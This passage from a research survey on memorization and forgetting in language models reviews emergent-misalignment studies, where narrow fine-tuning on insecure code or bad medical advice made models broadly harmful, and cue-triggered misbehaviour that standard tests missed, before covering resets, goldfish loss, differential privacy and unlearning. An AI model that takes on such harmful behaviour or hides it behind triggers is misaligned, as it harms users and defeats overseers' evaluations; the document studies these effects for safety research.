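| 27 billion | 26–43% |
| 110 billion | 37–53% |

The larger models may have been better at finding a rule that compares several facts about each crew, while the smaller ones relied on price alone. But making a profit is a competing goal, so this isn't quite a choice between a value and a superficial feature. The largest model came from a different family, one of its two results came from an earlier training method, and the smallest model was tested on a different selection of cases.

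Model size is a poor proxy for memorization because larger models differ from smaller ones in more than how much they store. Zhang and Emami avoided this problem by changing only the pressure to memorize, but they tested answers to questions rather than values. No published study appears to have varied how much a model memorizes and then measured which values it applies to new cases.

Such a study could train versions of the same model on examples in which a value and a superficial feature nearly always occur together, and vary the pressure to memorize across versions. The examples would need to include a few exceptions that a model could memorize instead of correcting its rule, as the network in Bayat and colleagues' experiments did.

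## Why narrow training can change a model's values broadly

Developers who train a model on examples of good conduct hope that it will generalize broadly from them. A model's bias toward simple rules, which regularization strengthens, can help because a rule with fewer conditions covers more cases. But a model can also generalize broadly from examples of one narrow kind of harmful behavior, as happens in emergent misalignment.

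### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. Afterwards the model sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, or called for the eradication of humanity, although its new training data contained nothing of the kind.

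Most of its answers were still harmless. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that 20 percent of its answers were misaligned on eight questions that the researchers had picked afterwards for their interesting results. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 percent.

Two control models did not show the effect. One was trained on secure code, the other on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. The second control suggests that flawed code alone isn't enough to cause the effect, and that what the code implies about an assistant that supplies it without warning also matters. But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) later found that a newer model trained on the educational examples misbehaved when a prompt resembled those examples.

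Schreiber and Goldstein got the same effect when they repeated the experiment with GPT-4o. They also fine-tuned twelve open-weight models and compared versions trained on insecure code with versions trained on secure code. Only two of the twelve became clearly more misaligned in both training runs. All twelve did when trained on reckless medical advice instead of code, which is less surprising because some test questions were also about people's safety.

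The researchers saved the models at intervals during training to see when the change happened. In the affected runs, models had on average acquired 93 percent of the skill of writing insecure code before their behavior elsewhere got measurably worse. With medical advice, the broad change came much earlier, at about 39 percent. So the models could learn the coding task almost completely without becoming broadly misaligned, but further training on the same examples then made them broadly misaligned.

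### A general and a narrow solution to the same data

Anna Soligo and colleagues (2026) investigated why training favours the broad outcome. In their early experiments, they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. Afterwards, about 60 percent of its answers to medical questions contained bad advice, and about 40 percent of its answers to general questions were misaligned. The rules "give harmful answers" and "give harmful answers to medical questions" fit such examples equally well.

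The researchers then had difficulty teaching the model only the narrow rule. When they mixed in good advice on other subjects, the model still became broadly misaligned even when only a sixth of the data was bad. Diluting the bad advice about twelvefold eliminated the broad misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5 percent of the time.

They succeeded by adding a penalty to the training objective:

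loss = error on the bad medical advice + λ × divergence on other subjects

The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved from those of the original model. The model could therefore change its answers to medical questions freely but was penalized for changing anything else. With a large enough λ (a million in one set-up), it gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. A smaller λ could hide the broad misalignment without preventing it. The misalignment appeared when the researchers scaled up the weights that fine-tuning had added, so the model had learned the general rule and the penalty had kept its effect too weak to notice.

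Soligo and colleagues then compared the two solutions to the same data. Fine-tuning had left the original weights unchanged and added a small set of new ones, called an *adapter*, so they measured the size of each solution by how large its adapter's weights were. They scaled each adapter up and down and recorded the error on the bad medical advice. The general solution reached a lower error than the narrow one, with smaller weights. When they added random noise to the adapters, the narrow solution got worse faster at every noise level. They also removed the penalty from a model that had learned the narrow solution and continued training it on the medical examples. It went back to the general solution and became broadly misaligned.

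The lower error is partly to be expected, since a model trained with a penalty can't fit the medical examples better than the best model without one. The smaller weights and the return to the general solution are stronger evidence. Weight decay also favours the general circuit in grokking because it needs smaller weights, but that circuit computes the right answers, whereas the general solution here is harmful on every subject.

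How simple a rule is for a model depends on what the model already represents. Soligo and colleagues also found that the general solution has more influence on pretraining text than the narrow one, as summarized in *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026). This suggests that pretraining had already given the model an efficient way to represent misconduct in general, which fine-tuning could use. The experiments don't explain why pretraining produces such a representation.

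The narrow solution is also easier to reach than these experiments suggest if the training data contain the right counterexamples. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared several safeguards on a 7-billion-parameter model. One was to add ordinary helpful answers, equal to 5 percent of the harmful data. The answers selected were ones that misaligned models predicted much less well than an aligned model did.

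| Training on bad medical advice | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| no safeguard | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| divergence penalty | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| selected helpful answers | 1.5% | 52.4% |

The penalty in this experiment applied to the harmful examples, which may be why it also weakened the narrow lesson. The selected answers left that lesson intact and removed most of the broad misalignment. A small amount of evidence about where the general rule stops applying can therefore overcome a model's tendency to learn it. These results come from single training runs and 24 test questions.

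### Why the general rule might come more easily

One conjecture is that the narrow solution pays heavily whenever its condition misfires. A model's training loss on a token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave that token, so a confident mistake is very expensive. Suppose the general model always gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.8, which costs 0.32 bits. The narrow model gives it 0.95 in 98 percent of cases, but in the other 2 percent it fails to recognize the question as medical and gives the harmful answer a probability of only 0.0001. Its average loss is

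0.98 × 0.074 + 0.02 × 13.29 ≈ 0.34 bits

The narrow model has a slightly higher loss, even though it gives the harmful answer a higher probability on average. Training would then favour the model that never checks the subject. But language models are good at recognizing medical questions, which weakens this explanation. A model could also treat every doubtful case as medical and still answer questions about dinner parties normally.

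Another account starts from how networks store concepts. A *feature* is a direction in a model's activations that represents something, such as a dog or a security flaw. If a network has more features than dimensions, some of these directions must overlap, which is called *superposition*. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) explains that an update that strengthens one feature may then disturb another. For example, moving the activations by 1 along one direction also moves them by cos 60° = 0.5 along a second direction 60 degrees away, but has no effect along a direction at right angles to the first.

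Gouki Minegishi and colleagues (2026) use this geometry to explain emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning strengthens the features that the narrow examples activate, and it also strengthens features for other kinds of harm because they lie close by. On this account, harmful behavior spreads as a side effect of how the model stores concepts, without the model having to learn a general rule.

Reddy and colleagues found that insecure code and unrelated harmful answers push a model's weights in related directions. For two models that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, they calculated how each of 12,000 code examples, half of them secure, would change the weights. They compared these changes with those that the models' own harmful answers to non-coding questions would cause. In a random pair of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one was the closer match 60 percent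 of the time in a Qwen model and 87 percent of the time in a Mistral model, compared with 50 percent by chance. The result fits the overlap account, but it would also fit if both kinds of harm strengthened one general rule.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives more direct evidence that fine-tuning relies on something already in the model. When the researchers removed a small set of directions from a model's activations throughout fine-tuning, the model did not become broadly misaligned. When they removed the same number of random directions instead, 27.5 percent of its answers were still misaligned.

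But training on different kinds of harmful data doesn't always produce the same directions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared the direction that separates misaligned from aligned answers in several fine-tuned models. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, where 1 means identical. Those for bad medical advice and insecure code were nearly unrelated, with a cosine of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised them to 15.3 percent.

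Li and colleagues also found that the misalignment spreads unevenly. They used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how close each of 822 test prompts was to the harmful training data. The farther away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers to it tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across groups of similarly distant prompts. Changing the format of the training data, for example by rewriting medical advice as computer code, reduced misalignment by about half on average. A rule such as "give harmful answers" should apply at any distance, so these results suggest that the models learn something less general.

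Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's state before fine-tuning partly determines where it will misbehave. Activations on the test questions before fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50 percent of the variation in how aligned the answers were afterwards. To look for a way to learn harmful data without the broad effect, the researchers also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, using many schedules for the size of each training step. The better a model fitted the data, the more misaligned it generally became. On more than 200 test questions, no run scored more than about 5 points out of 100 higher on alignment than a run that had learned the data less well. This supports Soligo and colleagues' view that ordinary training leads to the general solution, although the search covered only one model and dataset.

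Some of the damage may come from forgetting, because fine-tuning can overwrite a model's earlier safety training whatever the new examples contain. Zhang and colleagues saw some broad misalignment even after training on the most popular human answers to chemistry questions. Kaczér and colleagues found that training on secure code raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0.1 to 1.3 percent, compared with 4.0 percent for insecure code. Forgetting might therefore explain about a third of the effect of insecure code. It can't explain the effect of bad medical advice, because training on bad advice made 19.8 percent of answers misaligned, while training on good advice produced no misaligned answers.

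### Whether larger models are more susceptible

These accounts lead to different expectations about how model size affects the spread. If the narrow rule performs worse because it misfires, larger models should be less affected, because they should recognize the rule's condition more reliably. If the spread comes from overlapping features, it also seems likely to be smaller in larger models, which have more room to keep features apart. In the toy networks of *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), features never overlapped when there were as many dimensions as features. But a larger language model may also have more features to store, and related concepts may lie close together even when there is room to separate them.

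The finding that the general solution is more efficient doesn't establish how model size affects broad misalignment. A larger model may have a better-developed concept of harm, which would make the broad rule easier to represent, but a condition restricting that rule may also be easier to represent. If misalignment simply increases as a model fits the harmful data more closely, as Zhang and colleagues observed, larger models could become more misaligned because they learn the data more completely.

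Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models became more misaligned after narrow training. After training on insecure code, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67 across the twelve open models and GPT-4o. After training on medical advice, it was 0.90 among the open models. The result for code depends mostly on a few models above 200 billion parameters, including GPT-4o, whose size is an outside estimate. Models that were better aligned at the start also deteriorated more, even after the researchers accounted for size.

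In a newer comparison, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found no clear relationship. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen harmful datasets and tested them for eight kinds of misconduct, such as deception and discrimination, leaving out test questions on the same subject as the training data. They scored changes in misconduct by the share of the remaining gap to 100 percent that fine-tuning closed, as Liu and colleagues did for positive transfer.

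| Model | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 0.220 |
| Ministral 3 | 14 billion | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 billion | 0.001 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 0.079 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 0.197 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 0.306 |

The two Gemma 3 models scored almost the same despite a threefold difference in size, while Ministral 3 scored more than twice as high as the slightly smaller Gemma. Some of Ministral's score may reflect a loss of ability, since it also did worse on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The two newest models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, were the least affected. Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.8's unusual design may have limited what their adapters could change, so other kinds of fine-tuning might still affect it despite its near-zero score here.

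The two studies' results on insecure code are compatible, because Domingues and colleagues tested no models above 70 billion parameters, and Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects only above 200 billion. Neither study shows the steady decline with model size that a simple version of the overlap account would predict, but size is again a poor proxy for how much a model can store.

### Bad conduct on cue

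A model that learns the narrow rule can be dangerous in a different way, because it behaves well whenever the condition is absent. Dubiński and colleagues showed how easily tests can miss this by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, even models whose training data was 90 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers at most 0.4 percent of the time for GPT-4o and 2.1 percent for GPT-4.1.

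The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to write the answer inside a code template. The questions weren't about programming, but the format resembled the harmful training examples. When 20 percent of the training data was insecure code, 22 percent of GPT-4o's answers and 31 percent of GPT-4.1's were now misaligned. At 90 percent insecure code, those rates were 25 and 43 percent. Models could still misbehave when prompts resembled the harmful examples after further training on 10,000 helpful conversations.

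The ordinary conversations had taught the models where the harmful lesson did not apply, the same kind of information that let Kaczér and colleagues confine bad advice to medical questions. Their tests included the original questions in a code template, but could not detect harmful behavior under conditions that no one thought to try.

Good training examples can strengthen a hidden link between a cue and an unwanted behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on examples that combined an unwanted behaviour with a cue. On their own, these examples often had little effect outside the training task. When the researchers added examples of the same task with neither the behaviour nor the cue, the models began to show the behaviour on other tasks, but mainly when the cue was present. In one experiment, the rate of misaligned answers rose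 from 6.7 to 15.7 percent with the cue and stayed close to the original model's rate without it.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression in which regularization plays the main part. Suppose a model predicts the behaviour by adding up two features, the task with a strength of 10 and the cue with a strength of 1. In the unwanted examples both features are always present and the prediction should be 1:

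10a + b = 1

Many values of a and b satisfy this. Regularization favours the pair with the smallest sum of squares, a = 10/101 and b = 1/101. The task then accounts for 99 percent of the prediction and the cue for 1 percent, because a strong feature needs only a small weight. On a different task with the same cue, the model predicts 0.01, so the behaviour hardly appears.

A clean example has the task but not the cue, and the model should predict 0 for it. That adds the equation 10a = 0, so a must be 0 and b must be 1. Now the cue alone is enough to produce the full behaviour on any task. The clean examples have ruled out the solution that regularization led to before, even though the unwanted examples haven't changed.

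The same thing happened in a small network that reads handwritten digits. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on some images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The network rarely applied this rule to other digits, classifying 9.8 percent of patched ones as 7. Adding correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5 percent. Adding correctly labelled images of other digits instead lowered it to 6.2 percent, so the effect depended on the contrast between patched and unpatched images of the same digits, not on the amount of data.

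These results make it risky to check training examples one batch at a time, since a batch that does nothing alone may matter in combination with harmless data. The results come from two language models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and from data the researchers constructed. Clean data on unrelated tasks had a weaker effect or none. The regression doesn't explain why very large numbers of unwanted examples sometimes worked without any clean ones.

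A model evidently needs little capacity to store such a condition. In a harmless version of the experiment, where the behaviour was answering in German, Clarke and colleagues varied the size of the adapter 64-fold, and even the smallest one learned to respond to the cue. Limiting capacity may therefore not prevent a model from learning such a condition. Whether it learns one seems to depend more on whether its training examples show a contrast.

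Without that contrast, a model can draw a broad lesson from morally neutral examples. Earlier research found that GPT-4.1 behaved more generally like a nineteenth-century person after fine-tuning on obsolete names for American birds. Good lessons can also spread, as they did when Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on ethical advice. Compression favours a broad rule over a narrow one that fits the same examples, whether the value it spreads is good or bad.

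## Ways of making a model forget and what each costs

*Induced forgetting* is any step developers deliberately take, during or after training, that makes a model retain less about its training examples. Such a step should help the model with new cases if abstraction depends on forgetting, but harm the model's abilities if they depend on what it has stored.

### Resetting part of a network

*Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (Zhou, Vani and colleagues, 2022) studies *forget-and-relearn*, a procedure that repeatedly damages a network and retrains it on the same data. The damage has to lower the network's accuracy on its training examples but keep it above chance, so that some of what the network learned carries over to the next round.

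The researchers first checked what a network loses when its weights are damaged. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, a tenth of which had random labels. At each training step they copied the network and damaged the copy, for example by replacing some of its weights with random ones. The copy lost more accuracy on the mislabelled digits than on the others, even when the undamaged network classified both groups perfectly, so memorized exceptions were evidently more fragile than the general pattern.

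Zhou and colleagues then tried to target memorized detail. Earlier research suggested that a network classifies difficult examples in its later layers, so they reset those layers and kept the early ones. They used photograph datasets with few examples per class, which makes overfitting a serious risk. After ten rounds, a network trained on flowers classified 70.9 percent of new pictures correctly, compared with 66.9 percent for one trained equally long without resets. For aircraft, the figures were 70.8 and 65.3 percent. Resets brought no significant gain on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have far more pictures per class.

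The improvement came from the early layers, which weren't reset. When Zhou and colleagues froze the early layers after the first round and retrained only the later ones, accuracy didn't rise. When they gave the later layers new random weights each round, froze them and trained the early layers, accuracy rose considerably. The gain was much smaller when the frozen layers had the same random weights every round. The early layers seem to improve because they have to work with different later layers each round, which favours features useful to all of them.

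The finished network can remember as much as an ordinary one, because it relearns the difficult examples after every reset. Zhou and colleagues agree with Feldman that memorizing rare examples often helps, and they rely on the network to memorize them during relearning.

A network that forgets too little returns to its old solution, and one that forgets too much loses its progress. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) also reports that an intermediate amount of forgetting can make training most efficient. But it proves that a Bayesian learner, which updates its beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes, doesn't forget in the paper's sense. That suggests forgetting compensates for flaws in how networks learn and isn't required for learning.

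### Resetting the meanings of words

In *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting*, Chen, Marchisio and colleagues (2023) applied resets to a language model. A language model looks up a starting vector, called an *embedding*, for each token and passes it to the layers above, which they call the body. They pretrained a twelve-layer model on English for 125,000 steps and replaced all its embeddings with random ones every 1,000 steps, without resetting the body. Each reset made the model's predictions much worse until it had relearned the embeddings.

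Chen and colleagues wanted to make the model easy to move to another language. To move it, they froze the body and trained new embeddings on only 5 million tokens of the new language. Separately, they trained the body to decide whether one English sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Then they combined the two parts and tested the model on the same task in the new language.

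| Language | Ordinary pretraining | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 65.8% | 62.8% |
| German | 62.2% | 68.5% |
| Arabic | 41.2% | 59.5% |
| Thai | 35.3% | 59.7% |
| Average of 14 languages | 53.3% | 62.7% |
| English | 86.1% | 85.1% |

Guessing would score about 33 percent, so the ordinary model had learned almost nothing usable in Thai. The forgetting method lowered the English score by one percentage point. Chen and colleagues believe that a body which can't rely on particular embeddings has to learn more abstract reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the body had trained with newly learned embeddings more than a hundred times, while the ordinary body never had. The results fit both explanations. The gain also depends on data being scarce, since earlier researchers who used far more text in the new language got averages of about 66 percent from ordinary models.

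*Exploring Pretraining via Active Forgetting for Improving Cross Lingual Transfer* (2024) extended active forgetting to decoder-only models. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) got similar flexibility without resets. They found that language models pretrained with stronger weight decay improved more when fine-tuned. Some performed worse than models with weaker decay after pretraining but better after fine-tuning. Stronger weight decay also reduced overfitting to the training data, but it changed the models' internal representations in other ways too, so reduced memorization may not be why they improved more.

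### Leaving tokens out of the training objective

*Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) introduced a more selective method, the *goldfish loss*. The model reads the whole text, but training ignores its prediction errors on a fixed share of the tokens. The choice of tokens depends on the words just before them, so training skips the same tokens each time a passage recurs. If the choice were random each time, the model would eventually train on every token. To reproduce the passage later, the model has to guess the skipped tokens from general knowledge, and one wrong guess can make the rest of the output diverge from the original. If training skips one token in 50, a passage of 200 tokens has about four that the model must guess.

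Leaving out some tokens during training is enough to prevent most recitation. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) describes 8-billion-parameter models that saw passages from books 128 times during training. The ordinary model reproduced most of them almost perfectly, scoring above 0.95 on a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. A model trained with 2 percent of tokens left out stayed below 0.4 and did about as well as the ordinary model on standard tests, or better. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model family pretrained with this method. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that leaving out half the tokens also worked when models with 70 and 405 billion parameters were trained further. The larger model still recited slightly more after this training, probably because it had memorized some of the missing tokens in its original pretraining.

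The main drawback is that the model learns from fewer tokens. In the original experiments, a model that ignored a quarter of the tokens fell behind an ordinary one trained on the same text. It caught up once the researchers gave it a third more text, so that both models learned from the same number of tokens.

A model that can't recite a text may still have memorized facts from it. The goldfish loss trains the model on nearly every name and number in the text, and *TRAP* found that it hardly reduced the memorization of private details during fine-tuning. Most forms of regularization, including weight decay and dropout, did no better. They limit everything a model learns, whether or not other examples support it.

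*TRAP* therefore proposes a penalty on the unsupported part alone. The researchers split the data in half and train a reference model on one half. While the main model trains on the other, its loss on each token is

−log p + w × max(0, log p − log q)

where p is the probability it gives the correct token, q is the probability the reference model gives it, and w is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the token is a digit in someone's telephone number. The reference model has never seen the number and gives the digit a probability of 0.1, so the main model is penalized as soon as it goes higher. A medical term that both models can predict from the context costs nothing extra.

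In one test, 20 of 2,000 training examples had random numbers as answers, which the model could only memorize. The penalty brought memorization of these numbers close to the level of a model that had never seen them, and increased the error on the task by only a few thousandths of a nat. One drawback is that the main model learns from half the data. Another, which follows from Feldman's argument, is that the penalty would suppress useful one-of-a-kind labels along with the secrets, because the reference model can't predict either.

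### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits what a model can retain about any one record, whoever looks for it and however they look. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that are the same except for one record, and let M be a training procedure that involves chance. As *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outcomes S,

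Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. The same limit applies to anything people later do with the model, such as asking it questions.

Suppose ε is 2, δ is negligible, and a model trained without a certain letter would have a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the telephone number in it. Since e² is about 7.4, a model trained with the letter has at most a 7.4-in-a-million chance of producing the number. To guarantee this limit, the training procedure caps each example's influence on every update and adds random noise. The noise does less harm when it is spread over more examples, so private training needs very large batches.

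In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a billion-parameter model that it had pretrained in this way from the start. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Each update used about half a million sequences. In the company's announcement, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially doesn't learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but it can learn one that occurs in many.

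| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Choosing the likely continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |

VaultGemma performs about as well as GPT-2, a model from 2019. It falls furthest behind Gemma 3 on trivia, as expected if it can't retain facts it has rarely seen. But it also does much worse at choosing how a text continues, which depends less on rare facts, so the noise seems to have weakened its learning of general patterns too. Some of the difference may be unrelated to privacy, because Gemma 3 is a newer design.

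Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, compared VaultGemma with Gemma 2, a closer match because Google trained it on the same mixture of data, although the version they used has twice as many parameters. They asked the models to write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim. On scientific topics, 39.5 percent of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3 percent for Gemma 2. GPT-2 scored 39.1 percent even though all the articles were newer than its training data. VaultGemma wrote false claims instead of leaving out what it had failed to learn.

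In a separate experiment, Ramesh and colleagues taught a small GPT-2 model invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, over 15 passes through the data. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With ε at 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all, for the model to learn it. With ε at 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, however often they appeared. VaultGemma knows some trivia at an ε of 2, so these thresholds can't apply directly to it, presumably because its very large batches dilute the noise.

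The protection is weaker for text that occurs often. Google prompted VaultGemma with the openings of about a million training passages and detected no memorization. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, instead tested passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6 percent of these exactly, compared with 10.9 percent for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The guarantee still holds, because it applies to each copy as a separate record. For a passage in five sequences, the factor of 7.4 grows to about e¹⁰, or 22,000. Differential privacy thus removes the rare cases that a learner needs, according to Feldman's argument, but leaves much of the repeated text that a model could safely do without.

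Private training can still improve generalization when the alternative is severe overfitting. *LLM-CEG* (2026) compares private fine-tuning with an ordinary run that had almost completely memorized its data. On general text, perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among) was about 120 for the private models and about 180 for the ordinary one. Stopping the ordinary run earlier might have had much the same effect. In *TRAP*'s fine-tuning experiments, differential privacy prevented memorization only at settings that removed most of the gain from training.

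### Cutting memorized text out of a finished model

All these methods change how a model learns, so they can't show what removing memories would do to a model that had already learned to reason. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues came close to removing them from such a model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025).

The method relies on *curvature*, which measures how sharply a model's error rises when its weights move in a given direction. For a single memorized passage, some directions have very high curvature, because a small change along them stops the model from reciting it correctly. But these directions differ from passage to passage. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of a thousand texts, and another has a curvature of 100 for one text and 0 for the rest. The average is 1 for the first direction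 and only 0.1 for the second. Directions that many inputs share therefore have high average curvature, while those used for a single passage have low average curvature.

To estimate the average, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each weight matrix W they planned to edit, they recorded the activations that entered it and the gradients at its output, which show how a small change there would affect the error. They worked out the main directions vⱼ of the activations and the main directions uᵢ of the gradients. Each pair of directions defines one component of the matrix, and the matrix is the sum of them all:

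W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ

Cᵢⱼ is the amount of component (i, j) in the matrix. The estimated curvature of that component is λᵢμⱼ, where λᵢ is the average squared size of the gradients along uᵢ and μⱼ is the average squared size of the activations along vⱼ.

The edit ranks the components by curvature, keeps the highest-ranked ones until they make up 60 percent of the total curvature, and sets Cᵢⱼ to zero for the rest. If the λ values are 4 and 1 and the μ values are 3 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first alone accounts for 60 percent, so the edit removes the other three. Merullo and colleagues edited two matrices per layer in three of the model's 32 layers. The method doesn't need a list of what to forget, although they used memorized passages to choose the layers.

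The edit reduced the share of a set of memorized training passages that the model could recite exactly from 99.9 percent to 3.4 percent. It also made the model somewhat worse at predicting other text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees.

| Ability | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied (open-book) | 93–99% |
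| Questions answered from memory (closed-book) | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It fell by 78 percent on the heads of companies but hardly changed on the largest cities of countries.

The damage could be narrow. In one arithmetic problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model followed the same steps as the original and correctly found 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, but then it wrote that 20 + 80 + 160 = 220, where the original had given 260.

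Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorized many sums, or it may calculate with precise machinery that few other tasks use. The edit would remove either, because it targets components that the model doesn't use widely, so low curvature doesn't prove memorization.

### How far the edit supports a cognitive core

This experiment is the closest anyone has come to testing Karpathy's idea of a cognitive core, because it removes memorized text from a model and checks what the model can still do. Two results support his idea. The edited model could still reason logically after losing nearly all its ability to recite, so its reasoning can't have depended on the memories that were removed. It also answered questions well when given the source text, which is how a core that looks things up would have to work.

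The drop in arithmetic counts against the proposal, because arithmetic is a procedure and a core is supposed to keep procedures. The results also give little evidence that stored text had been distracting the model. Logical reasoning scores stayed near their original level on average, and only some tasks improved. Merullo and colleagues print one logic problem that the model got right only after the edit, but the model's written steps were wrong both before and after it. The edited model misread the expression and made a second mistake that happened not to affect its answer.

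The edit also did not make the model smaller. Its matrices are the same size as before, and it learned to reason while it had all its capacity and memories. The edit doesn't show that a model with a billion parameters could learn the same reasoning from the start, and the work of Huang and colleagues on rare tasks gives some reason to doubt that it could. Merullo and colleagues suggest only that their results might point towards smaller models specialized for reasoning.

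They saw a clearer benefit in an image classifier they had trained with random labels on 10 percent of its pictures. After the edit, the network gave the memorized label to 3.5 percent of those pictures, down from 81.6 percent. It gave the true label to 66.5 percent of them, although it had never trained on those labels. Accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent, still below the 77.2 percent reached by a network trained without any random labels. Like the addition models that Du and colleagues studied, the classifier had learned the general pattern despite memorizing the errors. Removing memories helped here because the memories were wrong.

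### Removed or only hidden

*Unlearning* makes a trained model forget chosen content. A typical method changes the weights so that the model gets worse at one set of texts but stays good at another. Merullo and colleagues compared their curvature edit with BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method that searches for individual weights to switch off. BalancedSubnet cut recitation of the type of passage it targeted to 6.0 percent, but the model could still recite 60 percent of a separate set of famous quotations, compared with 16.1 percent after the curvature edit. When BalancedSubnet suppressed a passage, the model mostly produced nonsense in its place.

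A model that no longer recites a text may still contain it. One way to check is to shift where the prompt starts. After two older methods, this increased the average length of exact recitation from 19 to 35 tokens and from 23 to 36. The average rose from 6.6 to 13.3 after the curvature edit and from 4.6 to 9.8 after BalancedSubnet, so all four methods had evidently left some of the text in the model.

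Ordinary forgetting in networks is often a loss of access too. According to *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), a model that trains on new facts quickly loses access to all its old facts at once, while the facts themselves erode more slowly and at different rates. The paper also cites experiments in which language models recovered lost abilities after a different prompt or a few old examples. Similarly, the mice that froze when researchers stimulated the right neurons had kept memories they no longer showed.

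Further training is a stricter test of whether a model has forgotten something than a new prompt is. In 2025, Bruce Lee and colleagues reported in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a few steps of fine-tuning can bring back what a model has supposedly unlearned. This happened even when they had trained the model to match the answers of another that had never seen the unwanted material, because the underlying ability was still in its weights. Merullo and colleagues expect that memorized text would probably resurface after their edit too, and don't claim to have removed it completely.

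*Distillation* avoids this by training a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. If the teacher has unlearned something, its outputs no longer show it, so a student that starts from random weights can't learn it from them. Lee and colleagues found that such students were much slower to acquire the unwanted ability afterwards. In the terms of the three-bit example, the student never had the content that unlearning had made the teacher ignore.

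Distilling an unlearned model into a new one takes nearly as much computation as training a new model. Lee and colleagues reduced this by adding noise to the weights of a copy of the unlearned model and using that copy as the student. With more noise, the student has more to relearn, but the removed content is less likely to survive. At the strongest setting, the student resisted relearning that content as well as a model trained from scratch on filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent of the computation. They showed this mainly on small models and artificial tasks. A student also learns only what its teacher's outputs reveal, so it will probably lose some rare skills that nobody meant to remove.

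### Adding the abstraction instead of removing the detail

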